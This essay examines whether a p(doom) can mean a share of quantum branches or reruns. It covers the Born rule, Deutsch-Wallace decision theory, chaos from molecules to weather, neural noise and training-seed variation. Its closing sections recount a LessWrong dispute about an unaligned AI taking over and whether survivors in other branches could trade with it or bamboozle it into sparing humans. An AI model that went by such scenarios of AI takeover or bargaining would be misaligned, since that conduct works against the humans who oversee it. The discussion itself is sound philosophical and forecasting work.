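Suppose a quantum measurement turns on either a red light, with amplitude of about 0.949, or a green light, with amplitude of about 0.316. In the many-worlds interpretation, both happen. If we count the two outcomes, each has a share of one half. Under the Born rule, an outcome's probability is instead its squared amplitude, also called its weight, which is 0.9 for red and 0.1 for green.

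Experiments support the Born rule. If someone makes the measurement ten times, there are 1,024 possible sequences of red and green, and each occurs in some branch. Only 56 of them have eight or more reds, but they have about 93% of the weight. In experiments like this, red comes up about nine times in ten. That result would be surprising if every sequence counted equally, and more surprising with more repetitions.

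Counting also gives unstable answers. Suppose the people who saw green then measure something else, with nine possible outcomes. Nine of the ten outcomes now have a green light in their past, so green's share has risen from a half to nine tenths. Its weight is still 0.1, because the nine new weights add up to 0.1.

Counting all the branches that decoherence produces, instead of just the outcomes, doesn't help. Saunders points out that the ratio of red branches to green ones would then depend on the details of the apparatus and not on the amplitudes, as long as neither amplitude is zero. If the apparatus were aligned perfectly so that only red could occur, there would be no green branches. With the slightest misalignment, there would be a huge number of green branches, with almost no combined weight. Real equipment is never perfectly aligned, so one could infer nothing from the count about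 the state the physicist had prepared.

A "share of branches" therefore has to mean a share of weight. The total weight of the branches that contain a catastrophe hardly depends on how finely one divides them, because they barely interfere with each other. The branches and what counts as a catastrophe both remain a little vague, but this vagueness is tiny compared with the disagreement between forecasters.

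Saunders finds simply rejecting counting unsatisfying, because it is then unclear how there can be a great many branches if they have no number. Saunders proposes dividing the quantum state into histories of equal, small amplitude and counting those. The number of histories with a red light is then the weight of red divided by the weight of one history.

| Amplitude of each history | Weight of each history | Red histories | Green histories |
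|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 900,000 | 100,000 |

The numbers depend on the amplitude chosen, but the ratio is always 9 to 1, as the Born rule requires. For weights that don't divide evenly, the rounding error disappears as the histories get smaller. If this method is right, Hubinger's figure could be a literal claim about more than a tenth of the histories that descend from September 2026.

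An obvious objection is that Saunders assumes the Born rule when he treats histories of equal amplitude as equally probable. Saunders replies that the method is old. Ludwig Boltzmann counted the possible states of a gas by dividing them into cells of equal size, and Planck and Einstein later did something similar for radiation. This shows that Saunders didn't invent the method to get the Born rule, but it doesn't explain why histories of equal amplitude should be equally probable. Someone who doubts that weight matters could doubt that too.

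In *Finite frequentism explains quantum probability*, Saunders describes the result as a kind of frequentism that needs no imaginary trials, because all the histories exist. People who turned to reruns because they distrust any probability that isn't a frequency would get a real frequency if many worlds is correct and they accept the equal-amplitude count.

*Conquering Mount Everett*, by Khawaja, defends the older kind of branch counting, which conflicts with the Born rule, and replies both to Saunders and to the objection that branches have no exact number. But Khawaja presents the conflict as a problem for the many-worlds interpretation. If people in a branching universe ought to count branches, the success of the Born rule in experiments is evidence that we don't live in one. So the argument doesn't support interpreting p(doom) as a count of real branches.

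### Why weight should guide belief

A probability of 0.9 normally measures how strongly you should expect one outcome instead of another. But in the many-worlds interpretation, someone who knows the quantum state knows in advance that both lights will come on, each in its own branches. Greaves separates the question of whether probability makes sense at all when every outcome happens from the question of why the probabilities should equal the weights.

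In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch approached the question through choices. Suppose you are about to branch and must decide whether to take a bet that will pay some of your successors and not others. Deutsch, and later the philosopher David Wallace, argued that anyone who follows a few principles of rational choice must treat the branches' weights as probabilities. *Three kinds of branching universe* (Wallace 2005) gives a simplified version of the argument, though the paper is unpublished and Wallace warns that it may not reflect his later views.

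The argument begins with two branches of equal weight, one in which an atom decays and one in which it doesn't. Bet A pays $1,000 if the atom decays, and bet B pays $1,000 if it doesn't. Suppose that just after the payment, some process erases all trace of which bet you made and whether the atom decayed. Both bets then lead to exactly the same situation, in which you have the money in one branch and not in the other. If you care only about having money to spend later, you should value the bets equally, which amounts to treating the two branches as equally probable. This holds even without the erasure, because you don't care whether it happens.

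With the red and green lights, the weights are unequal, so swapping the prizes does make a difference. Deutsch's solution was to divide the heavier branch. Suppose that whoever sees red makes another measurement, with nine equally weighted outcomes that don't affect the prize. There are now ten branches, each with weight 0.1, and by the first part of the argument they are equally probable. A bet on red pays in nine of them. If you don't care about the extra branching, the bet was worth as much without it, so the probability of red is 0.9. For weights that aren't simple fractions, the argument uses simple fractions just above and below them as bounds.

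The derivation depends heavily on not caring about the extra branching, but someone might, for example, want as many successors as possible. Wallace answers that microscopic events cause branching all the time, so nobody could keep track of it. He compares wanting more branches to wanting to date only people with a prime number of atoms in their bodies. The number of branches also isn't well defined, so there is nothing definite to want. He concludes that the derivation works only if branches are imprecise, as they are in quantum mechanics. The lack of an exact number, which seemed to be a problem for the branch reading, is therefore part of the argument for using weights.

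March, in *Is the Deutsch-Wallace Theorem Redundant?*, states the conclusion as a rule about credence:

C(A | many worlds is correct and the quantum state is ψ) = w.

Here w is the total weight of the branches in which A happens, calculated from the state ψ. The rule is like Lewis's Principal Principle, but with weights in place of chances. It also justifies the earlier formula c = E[s] for someone who is certain that the many-worlds interpretation is true. The theorem doesn't determine the weight of an AI catastrophe, which could be close to 0 or 1, depending on how much quantum events affect large-scale history.

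Greaves agrees that people should act on the weights but denies that the weights measure uncertainty. If you know that both lights will come on and that you will have successors who see each one, you have nothing left to be uncertain about. Greaves interprets a branch's weight as how much you should care about it, so a prize for your successors who see red should matter to you nine times as much as the same prize for those who see green. If the branch weight of extinction is 0.1, on this view extinction is certain to happen in some branches, and those branches deserve a tenth of our concern for the future.

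This interpretation makes the derivation harder to defend. Deutsch assumed that how someone measures a quantity doesn't matter if the quantum state and the prizes are the same. That is reasonable if you are only uncertain about the result. But different devices may cause different patterns of branching, and a person who cares about branches might care about those differences. Greaves therefore accepts the Born rule as a basic principle of rational action, and uses the theorem to show that the principle is coherent rather than to prove it.

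The physicist Sean Carroll and the philosopher Charles Sebens look for uncertainty at a later moment, after the world has branched but before you have seen which light is on. At that point you don't know which branch you are in. In *Why Probability in Quantum Mechanics is Given by the Wave Function Squared*, Carroll argues against treating the branches as equally probable then, though he admits it is tempting. This kind of uncertainty could apply to someone who wonders whether their branch is already heading for catastrophe, but it applies less directly to a forecast about branching that hasn't happened yet.

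### Price's and Kent's objections

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, argues that many worlds "provides something new for agents to have preferences about". An unlucky outcome that doesn't happen in a single world hurts nobody, but in many worlds it happens in some branches and hurts people there, so people can reasonably care about how good and bad outcomes are distributed between branches. Suppose a new AI system would greatly improve life in branches with 90% of the weight and kill everyone in the rest. Someone who would accept this as a gamble in a single world might refuse it if some people were certain to die so that others could prosper. That person isn't obviously irrational, but they aren't treating weights simply as probabilities.

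Price also thinks the argument assumes too much at the start. Its axioms are about which outcomes are more likely, but if everything happens, red and green both seem certain. Talking about which branch you will find yourself in doesn't help much, because people make deathbed decisions about futures they won't experience, and ordinary decision theory handles these without difficulty. This matters especially for extinction, because nobody will find themselves in a branch where everyone has died.

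Wallace had already replied to a similar objection from the philosopher Adam Elga, who pointed out that someone might want to be a physicist in some branches and a musician in others. Wallace compares this to having one square of chocolate and two friends, Alice and Bob. You might slightly prefer giving it to Alice over giving it to Bob, but would rather toss a coin than choose. Ordinary decision theory can accommodate this by treating "Alice gets it after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "Alice gets it because I favoured her".

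The reply is weaker if an outcome can include what happens in other branches, because people can then care about the overall distribution, as Price says. Wallace admits that some cases are harder to answer, such as choosing which of two civilisations to start on a new planet, but thinks they are too contrived to matter for everyday decisions. Decisions about human survival are much more like starting a civilisation than sharing chocolate. The derivation may therefore be convincing for laboratory bets but less so for catastrophe.

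In *One World Versus Many* (2010), the physicist Adrian Kent argued more broadly that Wallace's axioms aren't requirements of rationality, because people can break them and still act coherently. For example, someone might always do whatever is best for their worst-off successor. A defender can answer that this rule is useless in practice, because whatever you do, something terrible happens in some branch of tiny weight, so your worst-off successor fares about equally badly. The rule could guide you only if you ignored branches with very little weight, and then weight would matter after all. This reply deals with one alternative to Wallace's axioms but doesn't prove that every alternative fails.

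Kent also objected that precise axioms don't fit vague branches, and that the theory can't explain why experiments support it. The vagueness matters less for weights than for counts, because the total weight of an outcome barely changes when someone draws the boundaries between branches differently. The objection about evidence is harder to answer, because every sequence of red and green lights occurs somewhere, so it isn't clear what result could count against the theory. Greaves and Wayne Myrvold answered in 2010 that people can treat weights as they would treat chances when they learn from experiments. Ten greens in a row have a weight of 10⁻¹⁰, so anyone who sees them should become much less confident in a theory that assigns those weights.

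But if people can learn the Born rule from experiments, they may not need Deutsch and Wallace's theorem. March replies that without the theorem, many worlds wouldn't predict the Born rule, so the experiments couldn't support many worlds.

Some defenders think they don't need a proof. The philosopher David Papineau argues that nobody can justify acting on chances in a single world either, so the many-worlds view is no worse off. Price rejects the comparison because probability in a single world is by its nature a guide to decisions under uncertainty, while an Everettian first has to explain what the uncertainty is. As of March 2026, Blackshaw and Franklin find it unclear whether the many proposed solutions undermine one another or make it more likely that at least one is right. Both sides can accept that catastrophe has a definite weight if many worlds is correct, but they disagree about whether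 that weight is a reason to believe or do anything.

### Whether the weight of catastrophe grows with time

*Making Sense of P(doom)*, a 2025 post in the online philosophical essay series Axio, states the branch reading directly. According to the summary in *Axio Archive Study* (2026), a guide produced by AI agents, the post defines the objective probability of doom as the measure, or branch weight, of the timelines in which doom occurs. On this view, the probability is real but inaccessible in practice, much as a person may have an objective risk of cancer that no doctor can determine, so people have to rely on credences. *The Axionic Commitments* (McFadzean and ChatGPT 5.2, 2025), which sets out the series' assumptions, calls it a "category error" to confuse measure with credence.

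*The Physics of Harm* (2025), another post in the series, claims that a 20% chance of death "is not a mental estimate" but 0.20 real deaths across a person's future branches. That would be true if the 20% were a branch weight, but most medical risks are credences. A patient with a 20% risk may already have a fatal disease and die in practically every future branch, or not have it and die in practically none.

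Two claims in the summary of *Making Sense of P(doom)* seem to conflict. The first is that the probability of doom by a given date rises as the date gets later, towards a limit that may be less than 1. The second is that extending the timeframe doesn't increase the objective probability, because the branching structure is fixed from the start.

The first claim is correct. Write w(t) for the weight, measured from September 2026, of all the histories in which a catastrophe has happened by time t. Every history with a catastrophe by 2036 is also a history with a catastrophe by 2046. Therefore

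w(2046) = w(2036) + the weight of histories whose first catastrophe comes between those dates.

The added weight can't be negative, so w(2046) is at least as large as w(2036). The total weight of all histories is still 1, but catastrophe can take up a growing part of it while survival takes up less. Here are two invented examples:

| Weight lost to catastrophe | By 2036 | By 2046 | By 2056 | By 2066 | Eventually |
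|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the surviving weight every decade | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.271 | 0.344 | 1 |
| 10% in the first decade, then 5%, 2.5% and so on | 0.100 | 0.145 | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.187 |

The second claim is true only in a narrow sense. In the many-worlds interpretation, the quantum state in September 2026 and the laws of physics fix w(t) for every date, so asking about 2046 instead of 2036 doesn't change either number. But w(2046) can still be larger than w(2036). The series' own summary, *Quantum Branching Universe (QBU) Sequence Summary* (2026), estimates the weight of futures in which a person lives for 10,000 years by multiplying the chances of surviving each year, so the weight of survival shrinks as the period gets longer.

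The branch from which people measure also changes over time. In the table's top row, the weight of catastrophe by 2046 is 0.190 as measured from 2026. People still alive in 2036 would calculate 0.100 for the same date, because they start from a branch in which the first decade passed without catastrophe.

*Quantum Branching Universe (QBU) Sequence Summary* also includes an argument for matching credences to weights. If your credences differ from the weights, you would accept some bets that almost all your future selves would regret. But "almost all" means almost all by weight, so someone who doubts that low-weight successors matter less has no reason to be persuaded. The argument is circular in the same way as the attempt to define probability by what would "almost certainly" happen in a long series of reruns.

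### Collapse theories and Bohmian mechanics

If many worlds is wrong, there may be no share of real branches, but the number that would have been the branch weight can still have a meaning. In collapse theories, only one outcome happens. In the best-known collapse theory, which Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber published in 1986, every particle has a tiny chance per second of jumping to a fairly definite position. A single particle would typically go hundreds of millions of years without jumping. But a detector contains so many particles that one jumps almost immediately, and this settles the position of the detector's whole pointer.

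In this collapse theory, the chance of each result matches the Born rule almost exactly, so a branch weight of 0.1 for extinction would become roughly a 0.1 objective chance that everyone dies. Experiments could in principle decide between this theory and many worlds because, as Greaves mentions, many worlds allows interference between large objects that the collapse theory rules out.

Bohmian mechanics, which David Bohm published in 1952, also has one outcome, but nothing in it happens by chance. Particles always have exact positions, and the quantum state guides their movements. The quantum state still divides into branches, but the particles follow only one. Among exact replays from September 2026, the share of catastrophes is therefore 0 or 1, depending on the quantum state and the particles' exact positions at the start.

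Nobody can know all those positions, and the theory's usual assumption is that they are distributed according to the squared amplitude. Each rerun can therefore start from the same quantum state of September 2026, with the particles' positions drawn at random from that distribution, and evolve according to the theory's laws. The share of reruns that end in catastrophe equals the branch weight that many worlds would give catastrophe. Saunders notes that equal-amplitude counting also works here, except that it counts possible histories rather than existing ones. For someone who accepts Bohmian mechanics, this protocol has the advantage that its weights come from the physics. Someone who wants to know what would happen if something larger than the particles' positions had been different, such as a company's safety policy, has no special reason to use it.

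Some interpretations don't treat the quantum state as part of the world. According to QBism (quantum Bayesianism), a quantum state expresses a person's own expectations about what they will experience, so two people can assign different states to the same system without either being wrong about a physical fact. If QBism is right, even a p(doom) calculated perfectly from quantum mechanics would be a credence.

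## How small physical differences grow into different histories

Under the many-worlds interpretation, the branch weight of AI catastrophe can be far from both 0 and 1 only if quantum events can change whether the catastrophe happens. Similarly, if reruns differ only in the positions of a few molecules, those differences must be able to change the outcome. A molecule slightly out of place on the evening of 8 September 2026 has to affect something like a training run, a board meeting or an election before September 2036.

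Scientists understand fairly well how small differences spread from molecules to weather and people, but they know much less about how the resulting changes in history affect the outcome.

### Billiard balls, coins and digits of pi

Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated how many collisions it takes before quantum uncertainty decides what a group of colliding balls does. Quantum mechanics doesn't allow a ball to have both an exact position and an exact sideways speed. For billiard balls that move at a metre per second and travel a metre between collisions, the smallest possible uncertainty about where one ball will strike the next is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, a thirtieth of the width of a proton. But the balls are round, so a small change in the point of contact changes the angle at which they separate. If r is the radius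 of a ball and l is the distance between collisions, the uncertainty after n collisions is

Δbₙ = Δb × (1 + 2l/r)ⁿ,

where Δb is the uncertainty at the start. With a radius of 2.9 centimetres, each collision multiplies the uncertainty by about 70. After eight collisions it is as large as the radius of a ball, so it is no longer certain which ball will be hit next.

Albrecht and Phillips calculate that bumper cars must collide 25 times before quantum uncertainty makes it unclear which collision will happen next. For molecules in water and air, the number is less than one. The uncertainty about an air molecule's path is about 18 times the molecule's radius even before its first collision. They conclude that all the randomness in water and air is quantum in origin.

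They then extend the argument to a coin toss. The jostling of molecules in the water inside nerve cells makes the timing of a nerve signal vary by about a millisecond. They estimate that this changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn, enough to swap heads and tails. But their formula has the coin spinning about 640 times a second, and real coins turn only a few dozen times a second. At 40 turns a second, the same timing error would rotate the coin by only about 10 degrees. The calculation therefore doesn't establish that the toss is a quantum event, though it could still be one, because the noise might also change how hard the thumb flicks.

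*Randomness* (2015) takes the traditional view that a coin obeys Newton's laws, so anyone who knew its starting state precisely enough could predict how it would land. The two views are compatible if they are about different moments. Reruns that start with the coin in the air might nearly all give the same result, while reruns that start a minute earlier might split evenly between heads and tails.

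Albrecht and Phillips make the much broader claim that every successful practical use of probability has a quantum origin. They admit that a single counterexample would refute it. Sean Carroll suggested one, a bet on the millionth digit of pi, which no quantum event can change. They reply that such bets are fair only when the choice of place in pi has nothing to do with the digit there. Someone who knew pi well enough could pick only places where the digit is 1. They trace this independence to quantum noise in the brain of whoever chooses the place, or in a roulette wheel used to choose it.

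This reply may explain why nobody wins in the long run by betting on many digits, but it doesn't explain the uncertainty of someone already facing a bet on one particular digit. They can reasonably have a credence of one tenth that the digit is a 7, even though it is the same in every branch.

Albrecht and Phillips themselves set a limit on their claim that matters more for p(doom). They exclude a scientist's personal confidence in one theory over another, which they describe as a state of mind and not as randomness in the world. Confidence that alignment is hard is at least partly of this kind, so a p(doom) can mostly reflect this kind of confidence even if quantum noise decides every coin toss.

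### From molecules to weather

The random motion of air molecules is extraordinarily weak compared with the wind. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, calculated how soon it changes the wind anyway. In their simulations, the noise first randomises the smallest eddies, which then disturb slightly larger ones, and so on upwards. An eddy ℓ metres across becomes unpredictable after about

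t = 3.4 × ε^(−1/3) × ℓ^(2/3) seconds,

where ε is the rate at which turbulence turns motion into heat, about 0.04 in these units for air near the ground. For an eddy a kilometre across, that comes to 17 minutes.

The strength of the noise doesn't appear in the formula, because smaller eddies pass on their disturbances faster. An eddy half the size takes 63% as long. If each step up in size follows the same rule, the total time is the time for the last step multiplied by 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + …, which never exceeds 2.7 however small the first eddy is. Ordinary chaos, such as the map 4x(1 − x), has no such limit, because making the starting difference a thousand times smaller always delays the divergence by about ten steps.

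The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in 1969 that the atmosphere can't be predicted beyond a certain time, however small the error in the starting measurements. *The real butterfly effect* argues that Lorenz used the phrase "butterfly effect" for this absolute limit, not for ordinary sensitivity to starting conditions. In his model, the limit was about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

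No computer can fully simulate turbulence this strong, so Bandak and colleagues used a simplified model that keeps a single number for the air's velocity at each scale. They say their result still needs confirming in real fluids. Full forecasting models can simulate larger weather patterns, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues used them in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). They ran ECMWF's model ten times from each of six dates, with starting conditions that differed by a tenth of the current uncertainty about them. After 14 to 15 days, the runs differed from each other as much as randomly chosen states of the weather for that time of year.

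| Size of weather feature | Time until small differences randomise it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 10 seconds | Bandak and colleagues |
| 1 kilometre | 17 minutes | Bandak and colleagues |
| Up to 200 kilometres | Less than 3 days | Zhang and colleagues |
| Up to 1,000 kilometres | Less than 10 days | Zhang and colleagues |
| Midlatitude weather as a whole | 14 to 15 days | Zhang and colleagues |

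Zhang and colleagues found that the differences followed a simple equation:

dE/dt = (αE + β)(1 − E).

Here E is the difference between runs as a fraction of its maximum, α is the growth rate of large-scale differences, and β is the growth that small-scale processes such as thunderstorms add. If β were zero, a near-zero difference would take extremely long to grow. Because β is positive, differences still grow at a minimum rate even when E is almost zero. According to the equation, shrinking the starting differences much further would delay the divergence by only hours or even minutes.

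Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that forecasts often fail because of large-scale errors in the starting conditions rather than small-scale ones. Forecasters never know those conditions exactly, but this problem matters less for reruns that copy the whole atmosphere and displace a few molecules, because they start with only small differences.

### Forecasts beyond two weeks

Recent work with machine-learned weather models has reopened the question of the two-week limit on weather prediction. These models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 by one such model, GraphCast, to bring each forecast as close as possible to the actual weather. This cut the error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller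 set of forecasts run with more precise arithmetic, some skill lasted for 33 days. They suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather.

Finding these starting conditions required knowing the later weather. Some of the improvement seems to come from correcting GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, the forecast error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

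Whether nearly identical starts diverge matters more for reruns, and in GraphCast they do. After the first few days, the differences doubled about once a day. If the real atmosphere behaved like this, with no faster growth at small scales, a difference of one part in 10⁴⁴, roughly one molecule in the whole atmosphere, would reach full size after about 146 doublings, or about five months. The difference between two weeks and five months matters a great deal to a forecaster, but both are short compared with Hubinger's ten years.

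The lack of fast early growth in these models may also come from their training. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained twelve identical networks on different versions of data from a simple simulated atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals forecast well but missed the butterfly effect. Those trained on the full data showed something like it, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. The pattern was similar for Pangu-Weather. With steps of one hour instead of 24, small differences grew much faster, and useful forecasts lasted 2 days instead of 9.3.

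So a model can lack the butterfly effect because its data leave out the small, fast motions that cause it. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models that produce a range of forecasts. In all four, differences spread from small scales to large ones, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth poorly. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) also says the longer predictability can arise "within AI models". For now, the longer predictability in AI models is weak evidence that the real atmosphere diverges more slowly.

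### Conception and noise in brains

Once the weather differs, people's days differ too. Flights leave late, people stay at home, and couples go to bed at different times. At conception, tens of millions of sperm or more compete to fertilise an egg, each carrying a different selection of the father's genes, and a slight change in timing or movement will almost always mean that a different sperm succeeds. Within a few months of the start, nearly all the children conceived in one rerun would therefore be genetically different from those conceived in another.

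Genetic recombination adds more variation. When the body makes eggs and sperm, paired chromosomes exchange segments at places that depend partly on the random motion of molecules. In women this happens before birth, so reruns from 2026 would start with those exchanges already complete. In men it continues throughout adult life, and new sperm take two to three months to develop. If Albrecht and Phillips are right about water, quantum noise affects these exchanges directly rather than through the weather.

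Changes in who is born matter more for AI in reruns that start earlier. In reruns from September 2026, children conceived after the start would be at most nine years old by September 2036 and would be unlikely to have worked on AI. Reruns from 1940 would almost certainly not include Geoffrey Hinton, who was born in 1947.

Over ten years, noise in the brains of people already alive could matter more. Nerve cells send signals by opening and closing ion channels, tiny pores that let charged particles through. Heat makes the channels open and close at random, and each switch takes less than a millionth of a second, according to *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels*. *Stochasticity Versus Determinacy in Neurobiology* adds that this randomness can determine whether a cell fires.

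Most of this noise probably cancels out. *Solving difficult problems creatively* points out that in nerve fibres wider than about a thousandth of a millimetre, a single channel's signal is too weak to make the cell fire, so larger cells are deterministic. But a network of deterministic cells can still behave irregularly. In a simulation in *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, the output cells followed fixed rules, but the timing of their signals varied from trial to trial, even after the noisy input had stopped.

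None of this shows how soon decisions would differ between reruns. A stray signal might change a close decision within seconds, but might never change one that a person has strong reasons for. If a chief executive is almost evenly torn about whether to release a model, reruns could differ on the first evening. An executive who has already decided may need different news or advice to change course, and that could come much later.

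### Different histories with the same outcome

Reruns can differ in almost every detail and still end the same way. One of Zhang and colleagues' runs started on 24 December 2015 with tiny changes to the weather. Fifteen days into the run, northern Europe was slightly warm and most of the United States was extremely cold, whereas in reality northern Europe was unusually cold. But the run still had the usual winter areas of low pressure over the North Atlantic and North Pacific.

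AI could be similar. Reruns might have different presidents, leading companies and accidents, but the outcome could still be overdetermined. The share of reruns that end in catastrophe is close to 1 if every company still ends up using a training method that produces AI systems nobody can control, and close to 0 if alignment is easy enough for even a careless company.

Suppose a share s of reruns end in catastrophe, and two reruns have nothing in common after the first few months except whatever determines s. The probability that one ends in catastrophe and the other doesn't is 2s(1 − s), which is 50% if s is 0.5 and about 2% if s is 0.99. So we can't work out s from evidence that histories diverge quickly, however strong that evidence is. It only removes one reason for thinking that s must be 0 or 1, which is that small changes never affect anything important.

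In turbulence, as with 4x(1 − x), the share of runs with a given result hardly depends on the details of the noise. Bandak and colleagues tried two kinds of noise and found that the speeds of individual eddies followed the same probability distribution with both. The history of AI may be different, because one company's decision to release a model could permanently change the world's course.

### Retraining a model with a different seed

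AI developers can carry out small reruns in practice. A model's training usually begins with random numbers, which a program generates from a single number called the seed. The seed can also determine the order of the training data. Researchers can rerun a model's history with one change by training it again with a new seed and keeping everything else the same.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports such an experiment on fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data). The researchers fine-tuned each model five times, changing only the seed, and scored how harmful its answers were. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme example, a small Llama model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

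Whether the seed mattered depends on how we define the outcome. It made no difference to whether harmfulness increased in the five reruns, but it determined whether the score exceeded 0.8. AI catastrophe might also depend on whether a system crosses some threshold, in which case small variations would matter only when the system is close to it.

Larger language models may vary less between training runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared how models trained with different seeds predict the next piece of text. The predictions became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply and, in all but the smaller models, slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase. However, the models agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones. Dangerous behaviour may also be rare,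 so two models could agree on nearly all ordinary text and still differ in the few situations where one might act dangerously.

These experiments usually involve very few reruns. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measures how much cognitive biases vary between seeds using three seeds, and explains that such comparisons are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. Even five matching results would not rule out frequent exceptions. If 45% of seeds gave a different result, a random sample of five would still include none of them about 5% of the time, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

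Training a model again with a new seed also leaves most of history unchanged. The company, the data and the training method stay the same, and nobody reacts to the result. In a rerun of the world, someone might notice that a model behaves badly and retrain it, or a competitor might release a worse one first. If a method produces the same dangerous behaviour with every seed, that is evidence that the method is at fault, but it doesn't show how many reruns contain a company that uses that method.

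Variation between seeds can also disappear when there are many models. Suppose companies train a hundred powerful models, and each independently has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If one dangerous model is enough for a catastrophe, the share of reruns that end in catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 99.997%. If a catastrophe requires all hundred to be dangerous, the share is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The seed still determines whether a given model is dangerous, but in each case nearly every rerun has the same outcome for the world.

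## The dispute over whether the outcome is already settled

People who give a p(doom) rarely say what share of branches they expect to end in catastrophe. The fullest argument about that share took place in comments on LessWrong. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about extinction from AI, commented on one of his own posts that a 20% chance of survival doesn't mean survival in 20% of the branches that start from the present. He guessed that the outcome is "grossly overdetermined" and that people are uncertain which way it will go. By comparison, he wrote, there may be a better than one in a billion chance that something can travel faster than light, but nobody concludes that one photon in every billion does.

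Someone who agrees with Soares might be 80% sure that catastrophe has nearly all the weight and 20% sure that it has almost none. They would then give survival about a 20% chance, even though they think its weight is close to either 0% or 100%.

Soares was asked whether humans in surviving branches could trade with an AI that takes over in another branch. The humans would turn some of the matter in their own branches into whatever the AI values, and in exchange it would spare the people in its branch. Nothing can pass between the branches, so the AI would have to predict that the survivors would keep their side of the deal. The deal would be worth little to the AI if the survivors' branches had little weight.

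Matolcsi (2024) quoted and disputed Soares's remarks in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Soares and several others then argued with him at length in the comments.

### What 2⁻⁷⁵ measures

Soares had given a rough calculation in which humanity survives only if 75 quantum events, each with even odds, all go its way. Each event halves the weight of the surviving branches, which leaves 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²³. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would then value a star's worth of paperclips in those branches at 2⁻⁷⁵ of a star's worth in its own. Survivors who owned 2⁷⁵ stars (about 3.8 × 10²², within the usual range of estimates for the observable universe) would have to give up all of them to offer the AI the equivalent of one star.

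| Even-odds events that must all go well | Weight of surviving branches | Most that survivors with 2⁷⁵ stars could buy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ stars |
| 30 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.5 × 10¹³ stars |
| 75 | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ | 1 star |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ of a star |

Matolcsi treated 2⁻⁷⁵ as an estimate of humanity's chances and didn't believe it. Soares replied that the figure was only the threshold for buying a star, and that he had never tried to estimate the exponent. He did guess that the true weight was far below 2⁻⁷⁵ when a population has come nowhere near solving alignment and only branches with the same people count as survival.

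Soares also asked how many quantum events someone would have to control to turn a doomed world into a good one. That number can be a poor guide to the weight of survival. Suppose humanity survives if at least 120 of 200 even-odds events turn out favorably. Someone who could choose the results would have to set 120 of them to guarantee survival, but at least 120 turn out favorably by chance in about 0.3% of branches. So even if every route to survival needs more than 75 lucky events, survival can have far more weight than 2⁻⁷⁵, because there may be many such routes.

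A star may also be too little to offer the AI. Sparing people might slow its expansion into space, and Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of reach forever. To compensate an AI for a one-year delay, survivors who offered everything they owned would need a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to 32 even-odds events instead of 75. If they offered only a millionth of what they owned, they would need a weight of about 0.0002.

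### Illness, politics and births

Matolcsi accepted that a credence differs from a branch weight, but thought the world was too chaotic for the weight of survival to be as small as 2⁻⁷⁵. He suggested that over five years a nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt computer chip development, or the president of El Salvador might hear a good pitch for designer babies and legalise the experiments. Even if alignment is very hard, such events could help by giving people more time or producing cleverer researchers. They wouldn't have to be likely. If one branch in a million had such an attack, and humanity survived in one in a billion of those, survival would have a weight of 10⁻¹⁵, about 38 million times 2⁻⁷⁵.

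He argued that luck matters even within a single year. An important researcher may die, fall seriously ill or lose their career to a scandal, and he thought it hard to put the probability of this below 0.1% a year. Others lose a few weeks to illness. A year from now, a branch luckier than 90% of branches might therefore contain about a hundredth of a year more work of Soares's quality than a typical branch.

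If survival has a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵ overall, its probability within the luckiest tenth of branches can't average more than ten times that, or about 2⁻⁷². A hundredth of a year's work would then be worth less than 2⁻⁷², and a full year's work less than about 2⁻⁶⁵. Matolcsi gives a looser limit of 2⁻⁶². He allowed that such a small effect might still justify the work because the whole future is at stake, but he told Soares that working on malaria would be better if the figure were something like 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

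### The argument from one researcher's influence

Matolcsi also argued that quantum events help determine which child a couple conceives, so in some branches Soares's parents had a different child. If all the quantum events of the past 50 years could change the probability of solving alignment by at most 2⁻⁷⁵, then nobody conceived in that time could have changed it by more.

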